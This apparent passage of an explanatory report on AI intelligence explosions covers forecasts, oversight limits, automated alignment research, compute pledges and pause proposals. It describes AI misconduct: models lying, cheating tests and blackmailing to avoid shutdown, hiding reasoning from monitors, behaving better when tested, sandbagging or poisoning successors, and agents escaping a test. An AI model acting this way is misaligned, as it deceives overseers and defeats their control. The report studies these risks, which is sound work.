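| The square of intelligence | 11 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| Intelligence itself | 2.3 years | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
| The logarithm of intelligence | 5.5 years | 34 years | 246 years |

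The first row shows an explosion in the strict sense, since infinitely many tenfold increases fit into one year. The second shows ordinary exponential growth, and the third shows Felten's case. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Growth reaches infinity only if the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero, which is hard to imagine while a new leading model takes months to train.

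Felten thinks it very plausible, from his knowledge of computational complexity, that designing machines is like chess, but he doesn't claim to know it. The example also depends on how one measures chess skill. On the Elo scale, which chess players use, a 100-point lead always means an expected win rate of 64 per cent. When a player's Elo rating rises in a straight line, the odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially.

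The same ambiguity affects Lambert's prediction that progress will look more linear than exponential. Naam cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, correspond to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks a model can complete. Linear progress on the index would therefore still double task length repeatedly, and about five doublings would take AI from one-day tasks to one-month tasks.

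### What forecasters expected

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey on how likely a large acceleration was. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, a title earned through very accurate predictions in forecasting contests.

The main question was how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, a threefold acceleration. When comparing an old model with a new one, METR allowed about three months for adapting the old algorithms to more compute. A hypothetical panel of experts would decide when two models were equally good, based on the models' economic value.

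The experts' median answer was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. These answers are less sceptical than they look, because even someone who was sure of an explosion in 2031 could have answered zero. The two years had to end before 2029, so the acceleration had to start by about the beginning of 2027.

METR also asked how the forecasts would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5 per cent. But the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters doubted it even then. The experts apparently thought that doing a researcher's whole job was much harder than completing a month-long project.

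The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. METR asked about extreme events such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5 per cent for every event, and the experts' was above 18 per cent. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

The survey is at most suggestive, because it had only 18 participants and some of them seem to have understood the questions differently. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a larger survey from late 2025, in which the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon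 after the survey closed. But this was a narrow, checkable test with only 15 problems, so it doesn't show that the forecasters were equally wrong about the overall pace.

### Fast progress without an explosion

People who doubt the explosion still expect a great deal of change. Naam predicts "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology" and says he could be the next forecaster to underestimate it. Lambert expects AI to automate basic research on models and thinks it could soon be a drop-in replacement for most remote workers, which is a common definition of artificial general intelligence. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, argues that AI is a normal technology but makes an exception for a possible break caused by recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he takes that possibility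 seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Proponents reply that AI progress could outpace safety work without exploding. Suppose that, at its recent pace, AI would take six years to reach a level that people can't safely control with present methods, and that researchers need five years to develop better ones. The new methods would be ready a year early. If AI progress doubled in speed while safety research continued at the same pace, the dangerous systems would arrive after three years, two years before the methods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more broadly that if AI drove a century of technological progress in a few years, governments would face one hard-to-reverse decision after another, including how to deal with new weapons of mass destruction.

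Some AI companies already worry about the pace. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, while METR was measuring a doubling of speed at Anthropic. His co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the rate of acceleration determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

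Smith points out in Noahpinion that in about three years AI went from failing at four-digit sums to solving a problem that had defeated every mathematician, and that nobody calls this an intelligence explosion. He thinks slowing AI down might give alignment research time to catch up if progress stays steady. If an explosion is coming, he expects a slowdown to postpone it by only a few years.

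## Why superhuman systems built in months would be hard to trust

People who build a system far more capable than themselves must find a way to check work they don't understand, even if the system takes fifty years to build. An intelligence explosion would add other difficulties, mostly because people would have so little time to study each system before a better one replaced it.

### How human feedback trains a model

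A language model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant, because it may answer a question with something that resembles a random web page. Developers improve it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and training adjusts the network to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. After many rounds, the model follows instructions. It also refuses to help with a biological weapon, because raters gave refusals high ratings.

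Aschenbrenner, who worked on alignment at OpenAI before he wrote his essays, explains in the chapter *IIIc. Superalignment* where this method fails. Suppose a superhuman system writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has just invented. A rater has to say whether the code contains a backdoor, a hidden way for an intruder to get in. She can't tell, so her rating can't depend on whether there is one.

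If raters spotted nine backdoors in ten, code with a backdoor would usually get a bad mark, and training would make backdoors rarer. If they spot none, a backdoor doesn't lower the mark, so training doesn't discourage it. If the backdoor also improves something raters can see, for instance by letting the program skip a slow security check and finish sooner, training unintentionally makes backdoors more common.

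Aschenbrenner imagines a model that learns to run a business by trial and error, with profit as its score. Fraud can be profitable, so the model may learn to commit fraud unless someone notices and penalises it. He describes alignment as adding side constraints, such as "don't lie" or "don't break the law", to a system that is good at pursuing a goal. Even if people agreed on which constraints to choose, developers would not yet know how to make a system obey them once they couldn't tell when it was breaking them.

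Human feedback would probably weaken gradually, because judging work is easier than doing it. An expert can assess in a few hours a paper that took months to write. Developers have also hired better raters, and pay has risen from a few dollars for simple online tasks to about $100 an hour for difficult science questions. But Aschenbrenner points out that GPT-3 couldn't reliably have caught GPT-4 misbehaving, even though it only had to judge the newer model's work. AI assistants could help people by pointing out suspicious lines of code. He expects such help to work for a very long program, but he is less hopeful about a system whose ideas are as foreign to its overseers as quantum physics would be to someone who knew only Newtonian physics.

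### Ten years of progress during one test

Rapid progress makes test results go out of date. Suppose a developer spends six months testing a new system while AI improves at 20 times its former pace. When the test ends, the newest systems are ahead of the tested one by an amount of progress that would previously have taken ten years. That is more than twice the time between the releases of GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

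The table shows how much progress, measured at the old pace, would take place while people did jobs of different lengths.

| Length of the job | At 10 times the old pace | At 20 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 10 weeks | 20 weeks |
| One month | 10 months | 20 months |
| Six months | 5 years | 10 years |
| Two years | 20 years | 40 years |

Twenty is a high figure, since fewer than a fifth of the runs in Davidson and Houlden's simulation reached ten years of progress even within a year. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* uses a tenfold pace, at which a year of progress at the former pace takes about five weeks.

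AI could also speed up the testing. Suppose automated researchers can do five of the six months' work 20 times as fast, and people spend the remaining month reading the results, arguing about them and deciding what to do. The test then takes about five weeks, during which AI advances as much as it used to in 25 months. Twenty months' worth of that progress happens while people are reading and deciding. Automating the tests therefore shortens the gap a great deal, but a developer could then shorten it much further only by giving people less time to think.

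Once researchers find a fault, they also have to work out what caused it, try a remedy and check that the remedy did more than hide the symptom. Aschenbrenner imagines a team in the middle of an intelligence explosion that has caught its system misbehaving in a test and adjusted the training until the behaviour stopped. The automated researchers report that the alignment scores look good, and the team concludes, "So, we'll probably be fine?" Nobody on the team really understands why the scores look good, and a rival that has stolen the model is close behind.

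### When failures stop being minor

Developers have learned a lot about alignment from failures that did little harm. Aschenbrenner contrasts a chatbot that uses a bad word with a superintelligence that copies itself out of the company's computers and hacks the military. If AI advanced slowly, developers would see many moderately serious failures and learn from each where their methods were starting to fail. He thinks an intelligence explosion could take a company from the first kind of failure to the second in less than a year, so the first failure anyone noticed during it might already be a catastrophe.

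The damage also depends on how well everyone else can defend themselves. Chan and colleagues expect this to vary by field. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. They think defence could keep pace with attack in cybersecurity, where both are mostly digital. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and that the main difficulty is now patching them fast enough.

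Many sceptics of an intelligence explosion expect AI to become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything. Chan and colleagues concede that this would give society more time to respond.

### Designs that nobody has studied

Aschenbrenner expects a decade or more of research to happen during an intelligence explosion, so the systems at the end would have different designs and training methods from those at the start. Evidence about the early systems might not apply to the later ones.

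One of his concerns is that overseers could lose the ability to read a model's reasoning. Today's models work through hard problems by writing out their steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought. An overseer can read these steps and may catch a model planning to deceive someone. But writing loses much of the information in the network's internal state, because each token is a choice among perhaps 100,000 word fragments, while the state at each step consists of thousands of numbers. A model that passed this state directly to its next step would lose much less information, but it would leave nothing for an overseer to read.

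Researchers are already experimenting with models that don't write out their reasoning. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites one study that trained models to reason in internal states and another in which models did hidden computation while printing meaningless filler. An automated researcher assigned to make AI more efficient might well adopt these methods. Aschenbrenner thinks the systems at the end of an intelligence explosion almost certainly won't think out loud. That is a guess about which designs will be most efficient, and a developer willing to accept slower progress could refuse to use them.

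Even readable reasoning can leave out what determined a model's answer. Lermen cites evidence that this problem gets worse as models become larger and more capable. Chan and colleagues write that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee, citing OpenAI's system card, or safety report, for GPT-6 Astra. Unreadable designs could therefore arrive even without an intelligence explosion, but people would then have years to study one before the next replaced it.

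### Flaws that pass from one system to the next

AI systems already help to train their successors by writing training examples, scoring answers and reviewing code. A flaw in one system's judgement can therefore affect the next one's training. Suppose that a model wrongly approves 1 per cent of the misleading research reports it reads, and that each new model learns from the judgements of the last. After ten generations, that error rate would reach 58 per cent if it grew by half each time, or fall to about a thousandth of 1 per cent if it halved each time.

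Nobody knows whether such errors would grow or shrink. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*, Anthropic is least certain about alignment in a future where AI fully improves itself. A well-aligned system could find better methods for aligning the next one, but misalignment could also get worse with every generation.

A system with unwanted goals might also pass them on deliberately, which Chan and colleagues call "poisoning" its successors. For example, it could add training examples that teach the next model the same goals. People would be unlikely to notice if they relied on that system to check the examples.

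Scientists normally catch many of their errors because independent groups make different mistakes. A reader of *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 post by Anthropic alignment researcher Jan Leike, objected that closely related models would make the same mistakes, leaving no independent group to notice them. The reader added that research involves small judgements throughout, even about which results to plot, so people couldn't separate them out and check them.

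Anthropic's experience with automated code review doesn't answer this objection. The company found that a Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. It presents these bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed, so the result shows that a model can catch people's errors but is little evidence of how often it would catch its own.

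### Decisions that people are too slow to make

Once AI systems produce work faster than staff can read it, a company has to slow them down or supervise them less. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

Lermen estimates that ten thousand automated researchers, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day, while a thousand people reading full-time would get through about a hundred million words. The researchers would produce roughly 10,000 times as much as the people could read, so a 500-word summary would have to cover about five million words, the length of fifty long novels. The assumed writing speed is high, and some agents would be waiting for experiments to finish. But even if the output were a hundred times smaller, people could read only about 1 per cent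 of it.

They would then depend on other AI systems to identify what mattered. Dawn Song, one of Chan's co-authors, told the Wall Street Journal that people already need AI to monitor the work of AI agents, as Jeong Seung-pil reports. The monitors would also have to be trustworthy, and alignment researchers are still trying to work out how to make a trustworthy AI.

People could keep the final say over decisions but stop exercising it. Lermen cites research on other kinds of automation in which operators checked less carefully after the machine had been right a few times. An executive who has approved fifty good proposals for training runs is unlikely to examine the next one closely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists deliberation within companies, safety research and society's ability to respond as things that AI capabilities might outpace.

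### The argument from a single try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, make a more sweeping argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

*A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes their argument, which divides time into Before and After. Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist people's attempts to change it, so developers can safely study its failures and correct them. After, AI could kill everyone or resist being changed if it preferred to. The alignment has to hold After, in conditions that no test has fully reproduced, and if it fails then, developers may not be able to repair it. Lermen notes that developers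 now expect to be able to go back to an earlier model, retrain the system or pause, and that a strongly superhuman system might prevent all three.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares this to the Mars Observer, a space probe that cost $813 million. Its controllers lost contact after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked through a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Nobody could go out and repair it. Engineers could learn from the loss and build other probes, but Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity wouldn't survive a failure with superhuman AI to try again.

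The conclusion depends on three premises. The first is that AI will at some point become able to defeat everyone who might stop it, including people with advanced AI systems of their own. The second is that its alignment will fail to carry over from Before to After, leaving it with goals that conflict with human survival. The third is that people will learn too little from the failures they see Before to prevent the one After. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says that the book doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in a takeover, or what will happen before the first superhuman system.

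A failed takeover attempt might give developers a useful warning. An AI with only a 10 per cent chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected more powerful systems to arrive soon. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts this, but replies that a system with a 95 per cent chance would still be in a significantly new situation. That is a good reason not to treat a failed takeover as proof that later systems are safe, but it doesn't show that developers would learn too little from the attempt.

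The line between Before and After would exist however slowly AI advanced, but faster progress widens the gap between the last well-tested system before the line and the first system beyond it. With slow progress, the two could have almost the same design. If tests took six months and AI advanced at 20 times the old pace, the two could be separated by what used to be ten years of progress.

### The case that present methods carry over

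Optimists think alignment is likely to carry over because it has so far. In early 2025 this looked doubtful. Developers were relying more and more on reinforcement learning, and some researchers had predicted it would make models deceptive as they learned to act on their own. Leike recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tests, that OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and that most such models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He was nervous enough to write an internal memo at Anthropic, which he later said "didn't age well".

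He changed his mind largely because of automated audits. In each audit, an AI auditor receives a scenario, such as one where the model can prevent its imminent shutdown only by harming people, and tries to get the model to misbehave. Another AI then judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude 4 models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

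Anthropic used simple remedies to stop blackmail and similar behaviour: examples of good conduct, some practice tasks and synthetic data for the system that scores the model's answers. Such behaviour fell to almost zero in Sonnet 4.5 and was still that low when Leike wrote in January 2026. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes the same trend, in which more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, also calls most current models "pretty well aligned".

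Aschenbrenner suggests that present methods might also work on stronger systems because neural networks often generalise as their developers intended. For example, a model given human feedback only on English answers also tends to behave well in French and Spanish. Similarly, a model that has learned to be honest about things people can check might be honest about things they can't. He adds that a superhuman system that broke the law would probably contain the knowledge that it was doing so, and developers might only have to draw on that knowledge.

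The optimists also expect progress to come in small steps. Leike thinks an AI able to do alignment research as well as people will emerge from many modest improvements to existing models, so developers can adjust their safeguards as they go. They would only have to align a system about as good at the research as they are, rather than align a superintelligence directly. They could still understand that system's work, and it could help them align the next one.

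It is less clear how far the audits can be trusted. They detect only misbehaviour that the auditors know how to provoke. Developers keep changing a model until its scores improve, but the scores could improve even if the faults that audits miss remained as common as before. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Leike thinks this effect was fairly small in Anthropic's models. When the company removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, the model ended up less aware of them and less misaligned.

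A later model gives more reason for doubt. According to Lermen, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports that the model mentioned it might be in a test in about 1 per cent of transcripts, while probes of its internal state found signs of this awareness in 29 per cent. When researchers suppressed the internal signal, misbehaviour increased modestly. The increase suggests that the test scores made the model look somewhat safer than it was, though its small size supports Leike's view that most of the improvement was real. Leike's post was also written before July 2026, when OpenAI agents went beyond the limits of a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

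Leike says researchers are still working in "easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks whose results are hard to judge and made little progress. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* finds that alignment hasn't improved enough to match the higher stakes. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 per cent, but only with international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

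Small steps allow correction only if people have time to examine the results of each one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that, on the current path, the next few years would probably bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones, with AI increasingly driving its own development. Suppose a developer wants to complete one round of tests and repairs for each amount of progress that used to take a year. If a round takes a month, AI can advance at most 12 times as fast as before. The improvement Leike describes, from the Claude 4 models to Opus 4.5, took six months. If every round took that long, AI could advance at most twice as fast as before.

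## The case for turning automated researchers and compute to alignment

If AI advances faster than people can test and repair each new system, developers could try to speed up testing and repair with the same automated researchers that drive the intelligence explosion. Under this proposal, people directly align only AI systems about as able as human researchers, then put those systems to work on aligning a somewhat more capable generation. That generation helps align the next one, and so on up to superintelligence.

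### One successor at a time

OpenAI made this its official plan in July 2023, when its announcement *Introducing Superalignment* set the goal of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then using vast amounts of compute to scale up its work.

Mistakes in the first automated researcher could affect every later step, so OpenAI planned to check it in several ways. AI assistants would help people judge its answers during training. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

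Aschenbrenner contributed to the announcement, but in *Situational Awareness* he argues that aligning human-level systems won't be enough. AI's abilities are uneven, so by the time a system can do the parts of a researcher's job that are hardest for AI, perhaps planning and coordination, it will already be a superhuman programmer. People would therefore have to align somewhat superhuman systems first. He compares this to a bright secondary-school pupil supervising someone with a doctorate, which is hard but much more manageable than having a six-year-old do it. He also wants developers to have extremely high confidence in their methods before each tenfold increase in scale.

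In case alignment fails anyway, he recommends keeping the systems on computers with no outside connection, having other AI systems monitor them, and avoiding the riskiest training methods for as long as possible.

### Carlsmith's argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more general case in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up work on AI capabilities. In the other, people safely use AI to get better at handling the more capable systems that come next. If automation speeds up only the first loop, safety work still depends on slow and scarce human labour. Carlsmith expects that to end in disaster unless alignment is fairly easy or developers hold back a great deal on building more capable AI.

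The safety loop covers more than alignment research. AI could also fix software flaws before a rogue system exploits them, forecast dangers, or help governments verify an agreement to slow down. But Carlsmith considers alignment research the most important use.

He thinks the best time to do this is a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Developers would try to stay there as long as possible and get as much safety work from their systems as they could. Better precautions would widen the sweet spot. It may not exist, though, because a system able to help that much might already be able to take over. Even if it does exist, developers might pass through it too quickly to benefit.

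If developers can hold back only for a limited time, Carlsmith sees a case for doing so in the sweet spot, because an earlier delay would mostly give more time to human researchers. He also argues that starting earlier would give developers and governments practice at coordinating, and that people are right to be sceptical of anyone who promises to race ahead and stop at the last moment.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith compares two ways of reaching an aligned superintelligence. People could work out how to build one by themselves, or they could first build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Leike. This is AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building it should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could do the whole job alone, they could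 also do it this way. The second route might also work if people couldn't do the job alone, because the AI could solve problems they couldn't.

This is a good argument about what people could eventually work out, but it doesn't show that they would have enough time. Carlsmith also accepts that research at the level of top human experts might not be enough, however much of it AI did.

Staff who had such a system could still evaluate the work as it appeared and step in only when they found a problem. Carlsmith distinguishes having such a system from a "hand-off", after which humans no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or sound.

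### What 30 per cent of the researchers would buy

If a company's AI systems could do the work of 200,000 human researchers, assigning 30 per cent of them to alignment for three months would provide the work of 60,000 researchers over that time, or 15,000 researcher-years. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought that perhaps a few dozen people were working seriously on alignment, and a group of fifty would need 300 years to do as much work.

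The comparison is a little misleading, because many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished. If the AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, 4,000 copies can do the work of 200,000 people, and the 1,200 copies working on alignment would each experience the three months as twelve and a half years. They would be more like a large institute working for a dozen years than a small team working for three centuries, and they would have only three months of computer time for their experiments.

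Moving researchers to alignment also slows down capability research. How much it does so depends on the parallel-work exponent, lambda, which measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once. If a company moves a share s of its researchers, capability research continues at this fraction of its former speed:

(1 − s)^lambda

If lambda is 1, moving 30 per cent leaves 70 per cent of the speed. If lambda is 0.5, it leaves the square root of 0.7, or about 84 per cent. The table shows how long the company would take to make six months' progress.

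| Share moved to alignment | Slowdown if lambda is 1 | Time needed | Slowdown if lambda is 0.5 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 6.7 months | 5% | 6.3 months |
| 30% | 30% | 8.6 months | 16% | 7.2 months |
| 50% | 50% | 12 months | 29% | 8.5 months |
| 80% | 80% | 30 months | 55% | 13.4 months |

Moving 30 per cent of the researchers therefore gains about eleven weeks if lambda is 1 but only about five if it is 0.5. Davidson and Houlden used a median of 0.3 for a similar quantity in their simulation, which would give about three weeks. Even then, the 60,000 researchers on alignment would do about 33,000 researcher-years of work in the time the company took to make six months' worth of progress. Reallocation is therefore much more useful for increasing alignment work than for gaining time.

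If lambda is low, a company that moves 30 per cent of its researchers to alignment slows down by much less than 30 per cent. But if alignment research also has a low lambda, the extra researchers achieve less there too.

The table assumes that capability researchers keep all their chips for experiments. Taking some of those chips away would slow them further. If experiments are what limits progress, promising compute to alignment might slow a company more than promising automated staff.

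### The 20 per cent pledge

As part of its 2023 programme, OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. The newsletter *AISN #14* called the programme the largest single commitment by a leading AI company or government.

The promise was smaller than it sounds, because it covered a fifth of only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2 per cent of the new total. It was also unclear who would get the compute. The announcement called the new Superalignment team OpenAI's main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute. Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that the compute would go "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

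Less than a year later, the team no longer existed. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20 per cent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. In December 2023 the team still published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but according to one source, the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

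The same source said that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, or 5 per cent a year. It could even have meant 1 or 2 per cent a year at first, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

Five sources told Kahn that the problem worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never went back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team's work into broader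 research.

All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. Leike publicly confirmed that the team had sometimes struggled for compute but didn't give a percentage. On the loosest reading, OpenAI could still have kept its promise by providing most of the compute in the final year, up to July 2027, and by counting safety work on other teams. The lack of an agreed measure or schedule is a serious weakness in the pledge, because it meant nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

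According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that safety work had used about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July. AI-driven research had used about 12 per cent. These are the company's own estimates for a single week, and they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20 per cent, which was a share of all the compute it had secured. The 6 per cent figure doesn't necessarily mean that safety is neglected, because alignment experiments often need much less compute than capability experiments, as Carlsmith notes.

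It does leave plenty of room to shift resources to alignment. Suppose a company assigned the same 6 per cent of its automated researchers to alignment, then raised that share to 30 per cent. If lambda is 0.5 for both kinds of research, alignment work would go about 2.2 times as fast and capability research would slow by about 14 per cent.

Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety and limiting the compute that AI research agents can use, and suggested that tracking these shares of compute could help people judge the pace of AI development. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a wider set of metrics and point out that existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not show whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research.

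### Research that is hard to check

Capability research might be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment, argues a reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research*. The reader observes that companies can ultimately judge capability research by revenue or by the production of chips and electricity, but for alignment they have to rely on human judgement, which may be wrong.

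Carlsmith replies that much of alignment research is ordinary experimental science. Researchers might test whether a model hides its goals, disagree about the result and run another experiment to settle it. He thinks such work is about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics, and AI experiments are often faster. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reports an early trial in which automated researchers reduced ten faults that benchmarks can already measure.

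He worries more about what he calls conceptual research, such as working out how a future system might go wrong, or whether a set of test results makes a good argument that it is safe. No experiment can settle these questions in time, so people can only think and argue about them. Philosophy and political debate work in much the same way, and their disagreements can last for centuries.

Carlsmith plans to automate the experimental work first and use it to improve people's judgement of the rest. For example, automated researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce those results with the model's help. If they succeeded, that would show that the method lets people get reliable answers in a field they can't judge well themselves. The automated researchers could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical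 arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help readers find them.

Businesses want AI to do other work that is hard to judge, such as planning strategy or searching for cancer cures, so Carlsmith expects them to spend heavily on better ways to evaluate such work. Those methods may still come too late. If they arrived six months after AI took over capability research, and AI was advancing at ten times its old pace, alignment would start five years' worth of progress behind.

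Mistakes in alignment research can also do more harm. A company can retry a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance after trusting a bad argument that a system is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that automated researchers could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if none was trying to deceive anyone. Carlsmith's order of work reduces this danger, but the decision to build the next system would still depend partly on the kind of research people are worst at checking.

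### Researchers with goals of their own

An automated researcher with unwanted goals could do subtly bad work on purpose. Suppose it is testing a lie detector meant for its successor. It could test only the kinds of lies the detector catches, and the report would look excellent. A reviewer who usually finds honest mistakes might miss this, because the researcher would have designed the test to survive review. The researcher could also hold back good ideas, which would be even harder to notice.

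Some critics therefore think the plan is in the wrong order. Carlsmith quotes an argument by Connor Leahy and others that people must solve alignment before they can safely use AI to work on it, and that the plan never explains who will solve it. He reports that the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at least as of early 2024, wanted people to enhance their own intelligence before attempting the problem.

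Carlsmith replies that the first capable automated researchers may not have long-term goals of their own, especially if they resemble current models, and that a system doing a narrow job, such as studying a network's internal states, may not need any. If such goals do arise, developers might be able to detect and remove them. As a last resort, developers could use systems they don't trust, provided they could thoroughly check the work, get the systems to stop holding back and keep them from escaping. He finds this frightening and thinks developers should look for a different plan first.

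In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that models were secretly working against their developers. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't by itself prove him wrong, because an agent can exceed its limits without a long-term plan. But it casts doubt on the last resort, which requires developers to contain their systems.

Precautions also use compute, and Aschenbrenner thinks monitoring may need as much as the systems being monitored. In that case, a company with enough chips to run 200,000 researcher-equivalents could run only 100,000, and the same 30 per cent would provide 7,500 researcher-years in three months instead of 15,000.

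### Experiments and human judgement

Thousands of years of thinking won't help much if the researchers are waiting for experiments. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that this delay can be limited, because many alignment experiments study models that already exist. But if unwanted goals came from pre-training, researchers might have to repeat that stage many times with different methods. A leading model takes about three months to train, so a three-month effort would leave time for only one round of full-sized runs. Most of the evidence would have to come from smaller models, which might behave differently.

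Human judgement is scarce too. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work to train on, and its experts often disagree about which work is good. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic even in programming, where quality is easier to judge.

As with testing, adding automated researchers wouldn't shorten the time people need to decide whether to believe a safety argument. A company could let work on the next system continue while people decided, as long as someone could stop the work if they found a fault.

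Aschenbrenner wants companies to treat the decision to build each new generation of superintelligence as seriously as the launch of a military operation. In 2024, he saw no company prepared to take extra time before a training run or to give most of its compute to alignment. Carlsmith thinks there would be a great need for extra time even if alignment research were successfully automated, because doing that research frantically during an intelligence explosion would still be extremely dangerous.

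## The case for pausing

Even with a huge number of automated alignment researchers, some experiments would take months, and people would need time to decide whether to believe the results. The alternative is to slow or stop work on more capable AI so that safety work can catch up. Proposals for doing this differ mainly in when the pause would start and what would end it.

| Proposal | When it takes effect | What ends it |
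|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Now, before AI can do all AI research | Scientific agreement that building it is safe, and public support |
| Stop at human-level researchers | When AI can do safety research about as well as people | Enough progress on safety to go further |
| Safety case | Before each major training run or release | Good evidence that the next step is safe |
| Speed limit | Whenever progress exceeds a set rate | Nothing, because development continues below the limit |
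| Coordinated slowdown | When companies and governments agree on it | No fixed condition, though one proponent hopes to gain a year or two |

### From a ban to a slower pace

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. According to AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed it. Yudkowsky and Soares also want a worldwide halt, and their institute has drafted an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Their halt could last decades if people had to enhance their own intelligence first, as the institute's leaders have wanted.

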